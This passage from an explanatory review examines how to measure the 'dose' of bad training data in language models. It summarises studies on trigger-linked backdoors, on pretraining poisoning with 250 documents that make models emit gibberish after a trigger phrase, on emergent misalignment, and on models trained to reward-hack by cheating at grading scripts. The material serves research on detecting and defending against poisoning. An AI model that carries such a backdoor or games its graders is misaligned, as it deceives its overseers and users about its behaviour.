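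Benign data can even make bad data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

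With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them came from the German-speaking model, and was zero when none or all of them did. Testing the bad data only at full strength would have missed this effect, although that is normally a good way to find one.

Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind for misalignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks, with a system prompt that asked the model only to satisfy the grading script. When all the examples were bad, 6.7% of answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The rate was 15.7% when 20% of the examples were bad and the other 80% were good answers to similar tasks, paired with an ordinary prompt. It was 9.7% when general instruction data replaced the good answers, and 6.0% when maths problems replaced them.

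They explain the pattern with a simple regression model. In purely bad data, the task and the trigger (the name or the system prompt) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them calls for the unusual behaviour. It mostly learns to link the behaviour to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Benign examples of the same task without the trigger correct this. The strength of the learned link to the trigger is

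L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qb))

where p is the number of bad examples and b the number of benign ones. The similarity q is 1 if the benign examples have the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03. Adding 100,000 similar benign examples raises L to 0.76, while 100,000 unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

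Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so only the shape of the curve is informative. The formula also does not explain why enough bad data sometimes causes harm by itself, as it did in a Gemma model. The experiment suggests that a developer who tests a suspicious batch in isolation could miss harm that appears only when the batch is combined with the rest of the training set.

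### What "no effect at this dose" may claim

Anyone reporting a score at or near zero should state how large an effect the test could have missed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with 72 questions that counts a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. If the test uses one answer per question, a model with a true rate of 8% would pass about three times in ten. Collecting more answers would solve that problem, but it wouldn't address the variation between training runs. If a mixture produced a misaligned model in one run out of five, there would be about a 50% chance that none of three runs produced one.

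A small positive misalignment rate can also be misread. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on two harmless datasets produced misalignment rates of 4.5% and 5.9% by the usual criteria, slightly higher than the 4.0% other researchers had found after training on insecure code. A rate of 5% at a low dose is therefore evidence that the bad data caused harm only if a model trained on matched benign data scores clearly lower.

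Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o, trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and ordinary chat, gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But tests using the coding format showed that this amount of insecure code was not harmless. Even a test with cues can't rule out every trigger, as Mai and Kaczér acknowledge about their own defence. A developer who knows which training examples were bad can derive cues from them. Otherwise, the developer has to guess the cues or look for signs inside the model, such as increased activity in the persona feature.

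## Percentage, count, training time or model size as the dose

The dose of bad training data can be measured as a share of the dataset, a number of examples or a length of training. The choice matters most in comparisons between models, because doses that are equal by one measure can differ twentyfold by another.

### The same 250 documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of the share and count of poisoned documents. The researchers trained models from scratch on text that included a few poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of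 text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They tested every combination of size and text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger counted as working if adding it to 300 test texts raised the output's perplexity, a measure of its randomness, by more than 50. One hundred documents did not work reliably in any model, but 250 worked at every model size.

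| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Approximate final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, were enough for both the smallest and the largest model, so the growth of training sets seems to give large models little protection. If the documents' share of the training data were what mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest model's 0.0035%.

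The larger models in the table also saw more clean text, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. A larger model may learn more from each document, while more clean text may weaken what it has learned. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of text help separate these effects. In the smallest model, the poisoning began to work after roughly the same number of poisoned documents despite the fourfold difference in clean text.

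The number of documents needed is only nearly constant, however. In Anthropic's published graphs, the effect starts after about 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model, but after about 100 to 125 in the two largest. A dose of 250 was barely enough for the smallest model, which probably explains its weaker response. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended up between about 355 and 460. Counting only successes, with the cut-off of 50, would hide the difference at 250.

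Gibberish is also a simple and fairly harmless target, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not give the 72 models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might remove the effect. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour and found that the effect grew with model size when all models trained on the same corpus. In a single run, 2,500 documents had only a weak effect. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to the behaviour Souly and colleagues tested.

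### When the clean data matters

The number of bad examples is not a complete measure of the dose, even for a simple behaviour. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, the number of examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. In another experiment, the model needed more bad examples when each step contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the number of steps that contain bad examples matters as well as the number of examples.

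They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the set and β is the number of bad examples. By this formula, a set 100 times as large needs only three or four more bad examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula.

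The design of this experiment may have helped make the total unimportant. The bad examples taught the model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each one, the dataset also included a refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, so the most relevant clean data grew in proportion to the bad data. Only the amount of unrelated clean data varied independently.

Clean data of the same kind as the bad data can have a large effect. In one experiment, it raised the rate of German answers from zero to 72%. Clarke and colleagues checked whether the longer training explained the rise. Training on the 5,000 bad examples alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many bad examples produced at most 4%.

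They found a similar effect with outdated bird names, which can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. When trained on 600 outdated names alone, Gemma-3-4b-it did this in at most 10% of answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the rate to 77.3%, although the share of outdated names fell to about 3%. When the training set was just as large but contained only 100 outdated names, the rate was 7.7%. The model needed both enough outdated names and enough current ones to contrast with them.

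### Share, count and total

Share, count and total obey a simple equation:

number of bad examples = share × total

An experimenter who changes the share must therefore also change the number, the total or both. Jose and Stastny (2026) faced this choice in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They hoped the training would stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to cheat, but it did not. The training also made the model more misaligned before it had learned to cheat, so they tested whether diluting the documents with ordinary text would help.

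| Synthetic share | Synthetic documents | Ordinary documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56,454 | 56,454 | 112,908 |
| 10% | 11,290 | 101,610 | 112,900 |
| 1% | about 1,500 | about 148,400 | 149,899 |

Using all 56,454 synthetic documents at a 1% share would have required about 5.6 million documents in total. Jose and Stastny instead kept the total roughly constant and used fewer synthetic documents. From the first row to the last, the share of synthetic documents falls 50-fold and their number falls about 38-fold.

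Misalignment rose slightly with dilution. This supports the paper's conclusion that the high share of synthetic documents was not the cause, but the result doesn't show whether share or number matters more, because both fell together. The doses may also all lie on a plateau, with 1,500 documents already enough for nearly the full effect. Most of the misalignment came from a single test, on which the score had risen from about 0 to about 0.9 at the 50% share. A model trained only on the ordinary documents would be a better zero dose than the original Llama, and testing smaller numbers of synthetic documents would show where the effect begins.

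#### Damage to the whole model

Share is a more natural axis when the response is a model's general quality, because good and bad text then compete to shape the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models and compared each model with a clean one of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed

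Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share. An ordinary smooth theory predicts a = 2, so that doubling the share quadruples the damage, as doubling a small steering push does. In the experiments, however, a was not a whole number. Both a and C also changed during training and with model size, so a curve measured on a small or half-trained model can't simply be applied to a larger or finished one.

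Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponent with a simplified model in which rare, extreme data points carry much of the information, and a number q describes how rare they are. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If data is plentiful relative to parameters, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With q = 4, doubling a small corrupted share multiplies the damage by about 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. So even when the corrupted share is the right measure of dose, its effect can depend on the total amount of data.

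### Training time as exposure

An experimenter can also leave the training set unchanged and use the number of training steps as the dose. In the 2025 poisoning study, most models given 250 poisoned documents began to respond about halfway through training, while those given 500 began about a quarter of the way through. The models given 500 seem to learn the behaviour twice as fast when results are plotted against training progress, but the two groups nearly coincide when results are plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen so far.

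Some changes during training are abrupt. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarises two 2025 studies of such changes. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models by training only a very small add-on, and found that the directions behind misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps across model families and sizes. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes the parameters to change at a given step. Someone who monitored only behaviour would therefore notice the transition late.

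An abrupt change during training doesn't imply a threshold in the amount of bad data. Each training step acts on a model that earlier steps have already changed, whereas every dose in a sweep over the share of bad data starts from the same model. A jump during training could therefore come from feedback, in which a direction that has begun to form makes the next examples more effective.

A model can also train for many steps with almost no exposure. After training their models on the synthetic documents, Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Misalignment increased as cheating became common. It did not increase in runs of the original Llama that never learned to cheat, although they trained for just as long, so training time alone was not the cause.

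Once a model always cheated, it almost stopped learning. The training method compares several answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four answers all cheat successfully and score 1, the average is also 1, so none is reinforced. Accordingly, misalignment in the models trained on synthetic documents stayed flat from the point where they always cheated to the end of training. Two 24-step runs can therefore end up with about the same exposure, even if one starts cheating at step 8 and the other at step 16.

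Averaging over such runs can also make an abrupt change look gradual. The same thing happened with Tülu, whose answers to different requests flipped at different steering strengths, so the average over requests changed gradually. Aligning the runs at the step where each began to cheat would preserve the jump.

### Model size and apparent thresholds

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On this definition, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If model size is the dose, an emergent ability has a threshold. A dangerous ability could then be absent from every model tested so far and present in the next one.

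#### Thresholds made by the metric

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that such jumps might come from the metric. An exact-match test counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If each token in a ten-token answer is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
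|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 adds only about 2 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 would have a more than 50% chance of getting every answer wrong, and would then appear to lack an ability that had been improving steadily with size.

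Exact match, the strict metric, can still be the right one. Nine correct characters of a ten-character password don't open an account, so exact match shows when a model could break in. Accuracy per token is more useful for predicting when the model will be able to.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) attributes a recent jump in scores to the metric. Nine AI systems attempted six problems that each required a two-part answer. Eight systems got no complete answer right, and the strongest got all six. If the two parts are independent, requiring both to be correct squares the accuracy, which makes a smooth improvement look more sudden.

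Squaring distorts the scores only fairly mildly. A system that gets each part right 60% of the time would fail all six problems only about 7% of the time, and one that gets each part right 80% of the time would have the same 7% chance of solving all six. The strongest system was therefore probably far ahead of most of the others on the separate parts too. A score that gives credit for each part would show how large the gap was.

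#### U-shaped scaling and pooled questions

Performance can also fall as models get larger and then rise again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. For example, a prompt may contain an instruction to end a well-known proverb with a different word. A small model that hasn't memorized the proverb may produce a different word by chance. A medium-sized model has memorized the proverb and completes it in the usual way, which is wrong here. A large model has also memorized it but follows the instruction. Comparing only two sizes would miss this pattern.

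A U-shaped response can also contribute to a false threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent jump, as in this made-up example.

| Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 10 billion | 65% | 25% | 45% |
| 30 billion | 80% | 50% | 65% |

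Performance on the easy questions improves with size throughout, while performance on the hard questions falls before it rises. These trends cancel out in the average up to 10 billion parameters, so it looks as if size makes no difference until an ability appears at that point. Giving partial credit would fix the exact-match problem but not this one. Reporting the two groups of questions separately solves it.

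#### Thresholds that remain

Some thresholds don't depend on the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) replies to Schaeffer and colleagues with a retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has enough layers. Harder versions of the task require more layers, and partial credit wouldn't remove this limit. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that all such jumps are illusions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary benchmarks, where questions of varying difficulty could still produce a smooth overall curve.

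Averaging over random seeds can also hide jumps. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, models that differ only in their seeds can fall into two groups, those that have an ability and those that lack it. The average success rate can then still rise smoothly with size. If researchers train only one model per size, which is common because training is expensive, the size at which the ability seems to appear would depend partly on the seed.

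The dispute has narrowed but is not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Some of this evidence comes from following a single model through training, so it supports thresholds in training time more directly than thresholds in model size. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms.

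#### What else changes with size

Even a real jump between two models of different sizes may have a cause other than size, such as the amount of training text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens and one with 600 million on 12 billion. An experimenter could train both on 12 billion tokens, but the larger model would then have less than one token per parameter and be badly undertrained. No experiment can vary model size while holding both the amount of text and the amount per parameter fixed.

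Souly and colleagues' design avoids part of this problem. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on half the usual amount of text for its size (20 billion tokens) and a 600-million-parameter model on twice the usual amount (24 billion tokens). The larger model still tended to respond after somewhat fewer poisoned documents, so the difference probably doesn't come from the amount of clean text.

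Developers also tend to use lower learning rates for larger models. Since the learning rate alone changed the number of examples needed in GPT-3.5-Turbo from 20 to 90, it could shift a dose-response curve even if size had no effect. Finished chatbots may also differ in their safety training, so they are a poor basis for studying how size affects refusals or deception. A better series would use models that one team trained on the same text and gave the same later training, with several seeds per size and a separate test of the learning rate's effect.
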